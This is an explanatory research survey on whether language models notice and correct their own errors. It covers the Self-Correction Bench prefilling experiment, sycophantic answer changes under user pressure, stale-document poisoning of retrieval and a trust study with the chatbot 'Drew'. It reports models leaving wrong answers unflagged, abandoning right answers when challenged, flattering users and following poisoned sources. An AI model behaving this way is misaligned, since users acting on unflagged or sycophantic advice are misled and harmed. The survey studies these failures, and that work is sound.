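# Self-correction in language models and the detection of errors they do not flag

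## What counts as an error, a correction and a flag

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write false statements as fluently as true ones. Occasionally a model corrects a mistake within the same answer. Researchers study how often models correct their own mistakes, how people react when they do, and what can catch the mistakes that models don't flag. Researchers use the words "error", "correction" and "flag" loosely, so these need defining first.

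In a hypothetical case, an administrator asks a company's support chatbot whether she can switch off snapshot retention on a live storage server. The chatbot answers that the change is safe and gives the menu path. Two paragraphs later, it says that switching retention off deletes every existing snapshot. In one version, it then says, "That contradicts what I wrote above. The change is not safe, so export the snapshots first." In the other, it goes on to the next menu and ends without mentioning the contradiction.

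Both versions contain a self-contradiction, which is a pair of statements by the same system, in one answer or across answers to the same question, that cannot both be true. Only the first contains a self-correction, in which a system replaces its own wrong statement with a right one without being told which part was wrong. The sentence announcing the correction is also a flag, which is any signal to the user or the operator that an output may be wrong. A flag can come from the system itself or from a monitor. A monitor is anything outside the answer that checks outputs for errors, whether a program, another model, a statistical test or a person. The second version has no flag, so the administrator has received a silent error. An error here matters more than one in a trivia quiz because the answer is operational advice, meaning instructions that someone is expected to carry out on a working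 system, process or patient.

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, used a similar definition: two logically inconsistent sentences that one model generates from the same context. At least one of the sentences must be false, which makes contradictions useful for finding errors. The other may be false too, and both were false in 63.1% of the contradictions the researchers drew from ChatGPT. Many errors involve no contradiction, because a false statement can be coherent, as *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) points out. If the chatbot had left out the line about deletion, its answer would have been consistent but just as wrong.

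### Corrections and other changes of answer

A chat model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far, picks one and appends it. It does not go back to edit, so once the word "safe" is in the answer, the model can only add words after it. Many current models also write a reasoning trace before the answer. They generate this working text in the same way, and users often see only a summary of it or none of it.

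The effect of a correction depends on where it happens. If the model corrects a mistake within the same answer, the user sees both the mistake and the correction, and comes to no harm if she reads to the end before acting on the advice. If the correction comes in a later turn, she may already have acted on the wrong advice. If the model drops the wrong idea in its reasoning trace, she sees only a right answer. No error has reached her, so there was nothing to flag, and she has no reason to change her opinion of the chatbot.

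A change of answer under pressure is harder to classify. When a user writes "Are you sure?" and the chatbot apologises and gives a different answer, the change is a correction only if the old answer was wrong and the new one is right. Many experiments count changes in only one direction. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), for instance, keeps only the questions that a model answers correctly before the pressure starts, so it can record changes from right to wrong but not corrections.

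Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted both. He challenged four small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after each multiple-choice answer. Given room for a reply of 1,024 tokens, the model Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. With only 96 tokens it corrected 12.3% and abandoned 8.4%, and accuracy slipped by 1.3 points, a loss within the statistical noise. If *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, *c* the share of wrong answers corrected and *k* the share of right answers abandoned, the change in accuracy is

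(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*,

which is positive only when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For the longer replies that threshold is 76%, and the model started at 66%. On an easier set of science questions the threshold was 93.2%. A support chatbot that is already right 95% of the time would sit above both. If its rates resembled these, asking "Are you sure?" after every answer would make it worse. (Lee tested nothing larger than 8 billion parameters, so the rates may not carry over to commercial models, though the formula does.)

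*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4–11% of answers when the user only questioned the answer and 15–34% when the user made a false counter-claim. Chatbots do not always yield to pressure. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged output they believed was wrong and got flattery and other persuasion instead of a correction.

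Researchers call revision without any outside information intrinsic self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) distinguished it because "self-correction" had come to include revisions guided by tools, other models or the answer key. Results depend heavily on whether the model can check its work. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their own answers. On logic formulas, where a proposed solution is quick to verify, revision changed at most 2.1% of the items from right to wrong for any model. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of the items from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. In all these experiments, researchers asked the models to review their answers. Without such a request, models often leave their own errors uncorrected, and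 the Self-Correction Bench experiment measures this failure.

### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

An answer can be right or wrong, and flagged or unflagged. Suppose a support chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. It flags 20 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Right | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

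The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that are not flagged, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that are flagged, here 10 of 950, or about 1.1%. Both rates can be used to measure a separate monitor as well as the model's own warnings.

Of the 970 answers that reach a user without a flag, 30 are wrong, or 3.1%. That rate is low even though the warning system misses 30 of the 50 errors, because only 5% of all answers are wrong. When errors are this rare, aggressive flagging produces mostly false warnings. A stricter monitor that caught 45 of the 50 errors with a 10% false-alarm rate would also flag 95 right answers. About two of every three warnings would then be false, giving users some reason to stop reading them. In practice, the operator can count the 30 flagged and 970 unflagged answers, but has to estimate how many of the unflagged ones are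 wrong.

Accuracy alone, 95% in this example, does not show the difference between the columns. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) argues that most evaluations of hallucination, the field's usual word for plausible false output, treat confident and hedged errors alike. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish confident errors from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said their own work had done so.

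One public benchmark of factual questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), reports something close to a miss rate. It divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and admissions of ignorance. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, and the next lowest are 11% and 14%. Gemini 3 Pro, an older Google model, had a rate of 88% on the benchmark's earlier question set, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The two Gemini figures are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. But easy questions produce few wrong answers, so removing them probably explains little of the gap, and some models now admit ignorance far more readily than their predecessors did.

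### Why errors go out unflagged

The simplest reason for an error is that the model lacks the fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as the birthday is in autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that its training text never made clear. Their mathematical result is that a model fresh from its initial training on text should get at least as large a share of such facts wrong as the share that appeared exactly once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

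That explains the errors but not why models don't say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability *p* of being right is then worth *p* points on average, so guessing is never the worse choice. If a wrong answer loses a point, the guess is worth 2*p* − 1 on average and beats admitting ignorance only when *p* is above one half. AA-Omniscience's main score works on that principle, penalising wrong answers but not refusals.

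To flag errors usefully, a model must also be able to estimate its own accuracy, and older chatbots were bad at this. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports a Carnegie Mellon University experiment in which a version of Gemini identified fewer than one of 20 sketches on average but afterwards estimated that it had got 14.4 right.

In other cases the model can state the fact when asked directly but does not use it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 descriptions, each of which fitted two similar scientists except for one detail that ruled one of them out. They also asked about the relevant facts in two separate questions. Depending on the model and its settings, the model had answered both questions correctly in 36% to 80% of the cases where it chose the wrong scientist. Longer reasoning cut the error rate of Claude Sonnet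 4.6 from 23.9% to 6.2% but raised that of Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly, from 2.5% to 3.2%.

Their everyday examples come closer to operational advice. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models answer that one should walk, because short distances usually go with walking, but the car has to be there to be washed. Across 500 questions of this type, four models had error rates from 3.6% to 36.4%, although every question stated the decisive constraint. Answering "I don't know" would be odd here, since no information is missing.

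Kim and colleagues rephrase a question about ten times, without adding hints, to test whether a model lacks a fact or has it but didn't use it. The fact was accessible if any version gets the right answer. The model may still have the fact if every version fails, because another phrasing might have worked, so the test can only overstate how much a model lacks.

Finally, a model that answers correctly on its own may answer wrongly when given a false source. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents for the model to answer from. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, gave models genuine but outdated guidance on questions they had answered correctly unaided. One such document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5. The open Llama and Qwen models abandoned 30% and 37% of their correct answers even without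 being told to follow the document. The rate varies with the set-up. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a model with no special handling gave a wrong answer for 20% of the wrong contexts on questions it could answer alone. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, dates on the documents helped little, but an explicit statement of when the old guidance stopped applying helped a great deal. With that statement, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 test cases.

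This kind of error is hard for a monitor to catch because the answer agrees with its source. Two sources that disagree can also produce a contradiction. *ConflictRAG* (2026) gives the example of a vitamin D question for which the system retrieves both a 2010 guideline of 400 units and a 2020 guideline of 600–800 units. A conventional system may blend the two into an inconsistent answer with no flag. The storage chatbot could likewise have taken "safe" and "deletes every snapshot" from the manuals of two software versions.

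### Trust and reliance

A flag's effect on people depends on their trust and their reliance, which researchers have often conflated. Trust is a person's stated belief that a system is honest and competent. Reliance is what the person does with an answer: adopts it, checks it or rejects it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) makes the same distinction, treating trust as an attitude, to be measured with questionnaires, and reliance as a behaviour, to be observed. Trust does not always predict reliance. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) discusses "reliance without trust". An administrator on a night shift with nobody else to ask may follow a chatbot she thinks poorly of, while another may rate the chatbot highly and still test every command on a spare machine.

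A study that measures only trust can therefore misjudge a correction. After reading "That contradicts what I wrote above", the administrator might rate the chatbot as less competent, yet save her data by exporting her snapshots. Measuring only how often people follow the advice is no better, since someone who adopts all 1,000 answers in the table follows 950 right ones and 50 wrong ones. Adopting a wrong answer is overreliance, and detecting it requires comparing each decision with the truth. If she checks the 30 flagged answers and adopts the rest, she still acts on 30 of the 50 errors.

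In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed research up to 2025 and concluded that trust scores do not show whether people rely on right answers and reject wrong ones. They found only 22 studies that measured this with objective data. The participants in 20 of those were novices, so there is little evidence about people like the administrator, who know the system they are about to change.

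## Does a model notice its own errors? The Self-Correction Bench experiment

Suppose the storage chatbot writes that switching off snapshot retention is safe, and ends its answer there. It may lack the information that this setting deletes snapshots, or it may have that information and fail to use it. If it has the information, it might have corrected the same claim if the administrator had made it.

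Early experiments on self-correction could not distinguish these cases. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues had several models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. Earlier papers had reported gains, but in those experiments the software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the revision once the answer was right. With the same help, GPT-4's accuracy on the maths problems rose to 97.5%, but without the key, the models could not identify which of their answers to keep.

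### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025; since revised) separated the two explanations by putting an identical error in two places. Chat software gives the model the whole conversation as one text, with markers that show whose turn each part belongs to. In the external condition, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3, and the model then replies. In the internal condition, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter writes "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's turn, a technique called prefilling. The model continues as if it had written those words itself. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user and adds a short lecture on arithmetic, but when the same sentence appears in its own turn, it stops without correcting it.

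Tsui built three datasets of such errors. SCLI5, short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5", has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A or which of two numbers is larger, each with a wrong answer. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school maths problems in which GPT-4.1 planted a reasoning mistake. PRM800K-SC has 448 harder problems with real mistakes from other models' solutions. The 14 models tested were all open and answer without a reasoning trace: seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek-V3, Microsoft's phi-4 and Mistral Small. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each continuation reached the right final answer, so correcting an error without mentioning it counted the same as openly admitting it.

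The blind spot is

1 − (share corrected when the error is in the model's turn) / (share corrected when the error is in the user's message).

If a model corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message and 28% of the same errors in its own turn, the blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. A value of zero means that the position of the error makes no difference. (Tsui also sets the value to zero for a model that corrects nothing in either position.)

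| Dataset | Corrected, user's message | Corrected, model's turn | Model's turn, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

These figures are averages over the 14 models, whose mean blind spot was 64.5%. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B corrected about one of the 286. Four of the models also averaged a blind spot of 62.8% on logic puzzles and questions that require tracking shuffled objects, so the effect is not confined to arithmetic.

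Two closed models from Anthropic did somewhat better, with blind spots of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors when they appeared in the user's message but only 42.7% when they appeared in its own turn.

The blind spot is a ratio, so it can make a weak model seem to have a lot of unused ability to correct errors. On PRM800K-SC, Llama-3.1-8B has a blind spot of 88.9%, but it corrected only 18.1% of the errors even when they were in the user's turn. Most of its failures there were unrelated to whose turn contained the error.

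The two conditions also differ in more than who appears to have written the error. The model has to reply to a wrong answer in the user's message, but a wrong answer in its own turn may already be a complete reply, so the most likely next step may be to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of whose turn the text is in from that of its place in the conversation, and limits the claim to conversational role. This limitation hardly matters for the administrator, because "The change is safe" is also a complete reply.

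### What shrinks the blind spot

Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" helped less. On GSM8K-SC, they raised the share of errors corrected to about 60%, compared with 79.6% for "Wait". "Wait" doesn't indicate where the error is, so the models must already have been able to fix most of these errors.

Tsui added "Wait" only after wrong text, so these results do not show how many right answers would change if it were added after those too. An operator who does not know which answers are wrong would have to add it after all of them, and could run into the same problem as the reviews in 2023, which changed right answers.

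To explain why a model would leave alone an error it can fix, Tsui points to the examples that developers use to turn a raw model into a chatbot. These mostly show polished answers, because the people who write them seldom leave their mistakes in. Tsui counted seven correction markers ("Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm") in several public training collections. In five ordinary collections, at least three quarters of the examples contain no marker. In two large collections of text generated by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 markers in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, which accounts for some of that difference.

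To test the explanation, Tsui gave Llama-3.1-8B a little further training on 5,306 reasoning traces containing such corrections. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces were about subjects other than maths, yet the model improved on maths errors, so it had probably picked up a habit of correcting rather than new mathematical knowledge. On GSM8K-SC, it corrected 36.3% of the errors in its own turn, up from 1.9%. But part of the fall in the blind spot came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors, from 65.2% to 55.6%. Measured against the original 65.2%, its blind spot on this dataset would be 44% instead of the reported 35%.

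Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried a similar idea in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They inserted artificial errors into reasoning chains and trained models to recognise and correct them. Performance did not improve significantly even on simple tasks, and a model that caught its own error often repeated it. They attribute this to the mismatch between artificial errors and the ones a model makes itself. Tsui's training traces came from the actual work of reasoning models, which may be why they were more effective. But Tsui tested the retrained model on planted errors, so the result doesn't show that it would catch more of its own errors.

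The last piece of evidence comes from inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, and these shape what it writes next. Tsui recorded the numbers at the last token of each error and averaged the difference between the two conditions:

*d* = mean(*h*_internal − *h*_external),

where *h* is the list of numbers. Subtracting *d* from the model's state while it processes an error in its own turn makes that state more like the one it has when a user makes the error. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering. On GSM8K-SC, subtracting three times *d* raised the share that Llama corrected from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size left the share at 1.9%, and adding *d* instead of subtracting it brought the share to zero. With a stronger push, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens a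 new assistant turn before it made the correction, as if the earlier text had come from the user.

Steering supports the idea that conversational role affects correction, although it closed well under half of the gap to 65.2%, the share of errors Llama corrected when they appeared in the user's messages. Adding "Wait" barely moved either model's state along the steering direction, so it appears to work through a different mechanism.

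### Errors the models made themselves

Errors in a deployed chatbot are not planted, so Tsui also tested wrong answers that three small models had given and left uncorrected. Each answer was shown to the model that had produced it, this time as the user's text. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the errors. The groups of errors were small, with 76 to 274 in each.

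The headline figure of 64.5% applies to planted errors and compares how often models correct them in two positions. When these small models were shown wrong answers they had actually given, they corrected about 4 to 11 out of 100. Tsui says the 64.5% is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use, and treats the 4 to 11% range as a minimum for the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch.

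That minimum is approximate. A second attempt at a question can be right by luck, which would inflate it. A model may also sense that something is wrong without finding the right answer, and a warning would then be useful, but it isn't counted here. The sample also excludes errors that the models corrected unprompted, so it can't be used to measure how often they do that.

Natural errors are harder to catch, probably because they come from the same gaps in knowledge or skill that the model brings to the review, while a planted error usually contradicts what the model would have written. A model that can't do the algebra will probably accept the same bad algebra from a user. When Tsui excluded the two most difficult problem collections from one of the sources, the share of errors corrected rose from 6.1–9.9% to 10.5–12.5%.

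The errors that stronger models still make may be harder for them to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model, and suggests that strong models make fewer shallow mistakes. The comparison includes only one strong model, so it is weak evidence for a general rule, but the idea fits Tsui's results.

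*Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends that a model review its answer in a fresh session, where the answer appears as outside text. This should avoid the blind spot, although the paper does not measure that directly. But if the errors resemble the natural ones in Tsui's second test, presenting the answer as outside text will help the model correct only a few of them.

### What reasoning models have changed

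Developers train many reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model writes long attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. An attempt that goes wrong and recovers gets the same reward as one that was right throughout, so the model practices recovering from its own mistakes.

Models with and without reasoning differ greatly on planted errors. Tsui found small or even negative blind spots in reasoning models. Qwen3-14B, which can run with reasoning on or off, corrected 11.7% of the errors in its own turn with reasoning off and 84.3% with it on. With reasoning off and "Wait" added, it corrected 86.8%.

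Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, found a similar pattern with a different set-up. They let each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model alter a detail, and then let the original model continue. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated with 1.5, then wrote that the problem gave 1.2, and recalculated.

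DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 solved 96.4% of the school maths problems when left alone and 89.3% after an alteration. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the three smallest models fell from around 90% to between 9% and 12%. Silver and colleagues conclude that ordinary models correct themselves more than the literature suggests, but their results are fairly close to Tsui's. In Tsui's test on GSM8K-SC, Llama 3.3 70B corrected 27.5% of the errors in its own turn and Qwen2.5-72B corrected 58.0%. In Silver and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-72B solved 41.8% of the altered problems. The disagreement is mostly about whether 40% is a lot, and that rate is too low for someone about to run a command on a live server.

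The ability can also depend on style. QwQ, an early reasoning model, solved 66.4% of the altered problems when it had written the opening itself and 24.0% when another model had. R1 solved 87.0% even with the other model's opening. Silver and colleagues caution that all these alterations may be artificially easy to spot.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied how reasoning models handle their own mistakes rather than planted ones. They examined 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight models on competition and school maths, marked every point at which a trace reached a candidate answer, and compared each candidate with the next. In over 90% of cases, the answer stayed the same. The share of cases in which a wrong answer became right was mostly under 2%. The text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage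 points.

The 2% is a share of all second looks, including the many that followed an answer that was already right, so it understates how often wrong answers get fixed. If a model's first answers were right 70% of the time, a gain of 3.5 points would mean a net repair of about 12% of the wrong ones. That is still a long way from the recovery rates on planted errors. (Kang and colleagues' method also ignores any slip that a model fixes on the way to its first answer.)

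They then trained two ordinary models on traces with either one or six candidate answers. Training on the longer traces raised accuracy by 4.05 points more than training on the shorter ones, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Training that appears to teach self-correction may largely teach models to get the answer right the first time.

In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) later found the same repetition in three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, which they tested on maths, science and general knowledge questions. About 87% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, which the models proposed roughly five to nine times on average before they stopped. After a proposal in the middle of a trace, the next word was "Wait", "But",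 "Hmm" or similar at least half the time.

"Wait" in a reasoning trace is therefore poor evidence of a correction. Usually the model has rechecked its answer and reached the same one, which may be right or wrong. Cheng and colleagues link this rechecking to confidence. They had the models rate their confidence each time they proposed an answer, and extracted an internal direction that separated high ratings from low ones. Pushing the models towards higher confidence mid-trace removed about four further proposals and 1,300 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. A monitor that treated each "Wait" as a sign of an error would raise many false alarms and miss any wrong answer that the model gave without writing "Wait".

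### Tests on newer models

Tsui's test requires prefilling, which the makers of several recent closed models do not allow. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 among models that users cannot prefill. The newest closed model Tsui gives a figure for is the May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4. The results for open reasoning models suggest that current models would do much better on planted errors, but this is an inference from other systems.

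Researchers can still test how models handle errors that come from someone else. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models partly worked school maths problems, with and without an arithmetic mistake, and asked them to finish. On 100 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did as well with the mistake as without it. GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92%, which was not statistically significant, and the older GPT-4o mini fell from 98% to 73%. So some recent models can nearly always correct a simple mistake in work they are given. The experiment does not measure whether they would correct the same mistake in an answer they had begun themselves.

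The models also differed in how they repaired the error. In one problem, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the wrong figure, called it a typo and recalculated. Mistral Large reached the same correct answer without mentioning the mistake. Both replies score as correct, but a user would learn only from Gemini's that the working she had supplied was wrong.

When a model admits an error, its explanation of what went wrong may be unreliable. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six frontier models, compared a model's explanation of an error with the model's accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and found that these did not always match. A model that explains an error convincingly may still get the next such question wrong.

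### When the user objects

In ordinary use, the prompt to look again often comes from the user, as when someone asks "Are you sure?" This works rather like "Wait", except that people ask it after right answers as well as wrong ones. Lee's experiment with small open models counted the right answers lost, which Tsui's test with "Wait" did not. Longer replies helped a larger model in Lee's experiment, as they had helped Qwen3-4B.

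With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B corrected 21.8% of its wrong answers when its reply was limited to 96 tokens and 43.1% when the limit was 1,024. It abandoned about 13% of its right answers at both limits. The net effect of the challenge was a loss of 2.6 points at the shorter limit and a gain of 3.8 at the longer one. On easier science questions, Qwen3-4B abandoned 3.6% of its right answers at both limits, while its corrections rose from 21.3% to 49.6% with the longer one. In these cases, cutting replies short mainly prevented corrections and had little effect on how often the models abandoned right answers. A support chatbot limited to brief replies could lose much of the benefit of being questioned.

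Qwen3-4B still caved in when allowed longer replies, abandoning 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%. Lee did not find a simple way to suppress caving without also suppressing correction. When Qwen3-4B had to answer the challenge immediately, a push on its internal state reduced the share of right answers abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Telling the model in its standing instructions not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect with short replies.

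On the general knowledge questions, another model, OLMo-2 7B, usually apologised when challenged and then gave the same answer again. It opened 80% of its longer replies to the challenge with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but it abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers and corrected 33.7% of its wrong ones.

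## Does correcting itself preserve a chatbot's credibility? The "Drew" experiment

When a chatbot corrects itself, the user learns the right answer and also that the chatbot gave her a wrong one. The administrator who reads "That contradicts what I wrote above" might trust the chatbot less for making the mistake, or more for admitting it. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) compared a chatbot correcting its own error with a web page or a second chatbot correcting it. They conclude that only self-correction repairs the error without damaging the chatbot's credibility. Their results support the narrower claim that people rate a chatbot higher when it delivers the correction itself than when one of the other sources does.

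### The set-up and the results

Sen and Lee recruited 120 native English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each spent about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4o for its small talk. In the first phase, Drew asked questions such as whether the participant had a favourite dish, and volunteered that its own favourite cuisine was Italian. Drew then made a false statement about health, and the participant rated their belief in it from 1 to 7. After a third phase of more small talk, participants received a correction. It came from a web page, from Drew, or from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, with 40 people randomly assigned to each.

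The two false statements were that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron and that people who have trouble falling asleep should stay in bed, both common misconceptions. Participants also rated true statements, to avoid arousing suspicion. The corrections followed a format called the truth sandwich, which states the fact before and after mentioning the error. The correcting chatbot asked participants for their reasons, challenged those reasons with evidence and invited participants to reflect. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about Drew, such as "Drew was trustworthy" and "Drew was an expert", on a seven-point scale.

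| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness (SD) | Drew's expertise (SD) | Fall in false belief (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 (1.14) | 5.52 (1.06) | 2.79 (1.63) |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 (1.47) | 4.72 (1.56) | 3.00 (1.89) |
| Web page | 4.76 (1.45) | 4.78 (1.44) | 2.61 (1.57) |

Drew scored about 0.8 points higher on both trustworthiness and expertise when it corrected itself than when the web page or Dr. Kerry made the correction. An analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave *F*(2, 99) = 4.00, *p* = .021 for trustworthiness and *F*(2, 99) = 3.52, *p* = .033 for expertise. In the four comparisons between self-correction and another source, *p* ranged from .022 to .037, and the gap was about 0.6 standard deviations, conventionally a medium effect. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, from roughly 0.2 to 1.4 points.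 Drew's scores were almost identical whether the correction came from the web page or Dr. Kerry.

Belief in the false statements fell by similar amounts in all three groups (*F*(2, 99) = 0.45, *p* = .638). Sen and Lee describe the three sources as equally effective, but the experiment was too small to establish that. Its results are compatible with Dr. Kerry reducing false belief by anywhere from about one point more than Drew to about 0.7 points less. The experiment does show that people can accept a correction and still think less of the chatbot that made the error.

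### Did self-correction really do no damage?

Showing that an error did no damage requires a baseline, but Sen and Lee had no group in which Drew made no error, no group in which the error stood uncorrected, and no rating of Drew from before the error. If people would have rated an error-free Drew at 6.2 for trustworthiness, the mistake lowered its rating by 0.6 points even with self-correction. If they would have rated it at 5.6, the mistake made no difference, and if at 5.2, the mistake raised the rating. The data fit all three possibilities. Sen and Lee acknowledge that some people in the self-correction group did not fully regain their earlier trust.

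If the experiment had included a group that saw the error but no correction, that group might have rated Drew higher than any of the groups that saw a correction, because people who never learn that the spinach claim is false have no reason to mark Drew down for it. An operator who judged chatbots by trust scores alone would then have little incentive to make them correct themselves.

The analysis also leaves out 18 of the 120 participants, and Sen and Lee do not explain why. The second number in *F*(2, 99) is the number of participants minus the number of groups, so these tests cover 102 people. The reported correlations are consistent with groups of 33 for self-correction, 33 for Dr. Kerry and 36 for the web page. Losing seven of 40 people from the self-correction group could matter if they were the ones Drew had annoyed most. If those seven had given Drew an average of 4 for trustworthiness,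 the group's score would have been 5.3 instead of 5.6.

Even without that problem, the size of the effect is uncertain. Sen and Lee calculate that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect that accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The effects they found were smaller, at 7.5% and 6.6%, so a repeat with the same number of participants could easily miss them.

Drew's higher scores may also have a simpler explanation than respect for owning up, which is that participants credit whichever chatbot delivers the correction with knowing the answer. In the self-correction group, Drew finished with an accurate and well-argued lesson on the subject it had got wrong. In the expert group, Dr. Kerry gave the lesson, and participants rated Dr. Kerry's expertise at 5.59, almost the same as Drew's 5.52 in the self-correction group. An experiment in which Drew corrects somebody else's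 mistake could separate the two explanations.

The researchers chose Drew's false statement and scripted the correction, so the correction was always right and Drew did not have to detect the error. Real models seldom correct their own errors unprompted. The experiment measures how people respond to a perfect correction on a subject where a mistake would do them little harm. It also measures trust but not reliance, because participants never had to decide whether to act on Drew's next piece of advice. The administrator faces that decision after her chatbot retracts its first piece of advice.

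### Does it help if people like the chatbot?

Sen and Lee's other main claim is that a bond with the chatbot makes its corrections more persuasive. All three groups liked Drew, on average rating statements such as "Drew is pleasant to be with" above 6. In the self-correction group, people who reported disclosing more about themselves also changed their beliefs more (*r* = .38, *p* = .028). The correlation was close to zero when Dr. Kerry or the web page made the correction (−.12 and −.02).

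This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings. A test of whether the correlation was stronger with Drew's correction than with Dr. Kerry's gave *p* = .045. Sen and Lee do not report the same test comparing Drew with the web page, but their figures imply a *p* of about .09, which would not be significant.

They also report that four questionnaire scores together explain 82.5% of the variation in belief change in the self-correction group. That would be an extraordinary result for a survey of 33 people. Their *F* value of 34.22 suggests that they fitted the regression without a constant term, in which case the software measures variation from zero instead of from the group's average. On that measure, predicting the average change of 2.79 for everyone would already explain about 75% of the variation.

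Another problem is that participants answered the questions about their bond with Drew after the correction, so those who found the correction convincing may have looked back on the whole conversation more warmly.

Sen and Lee nevertheless advise designers to build rapport to prepare for later corrections. Rapport may also have made the original error more believable. One participant in the web-page group thought Drew had seemed credible probably because it was so pleasant. Another, in the expert group, decided Drew had been "super friendly" to cover up a wish to lie.

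### Honesty and competence

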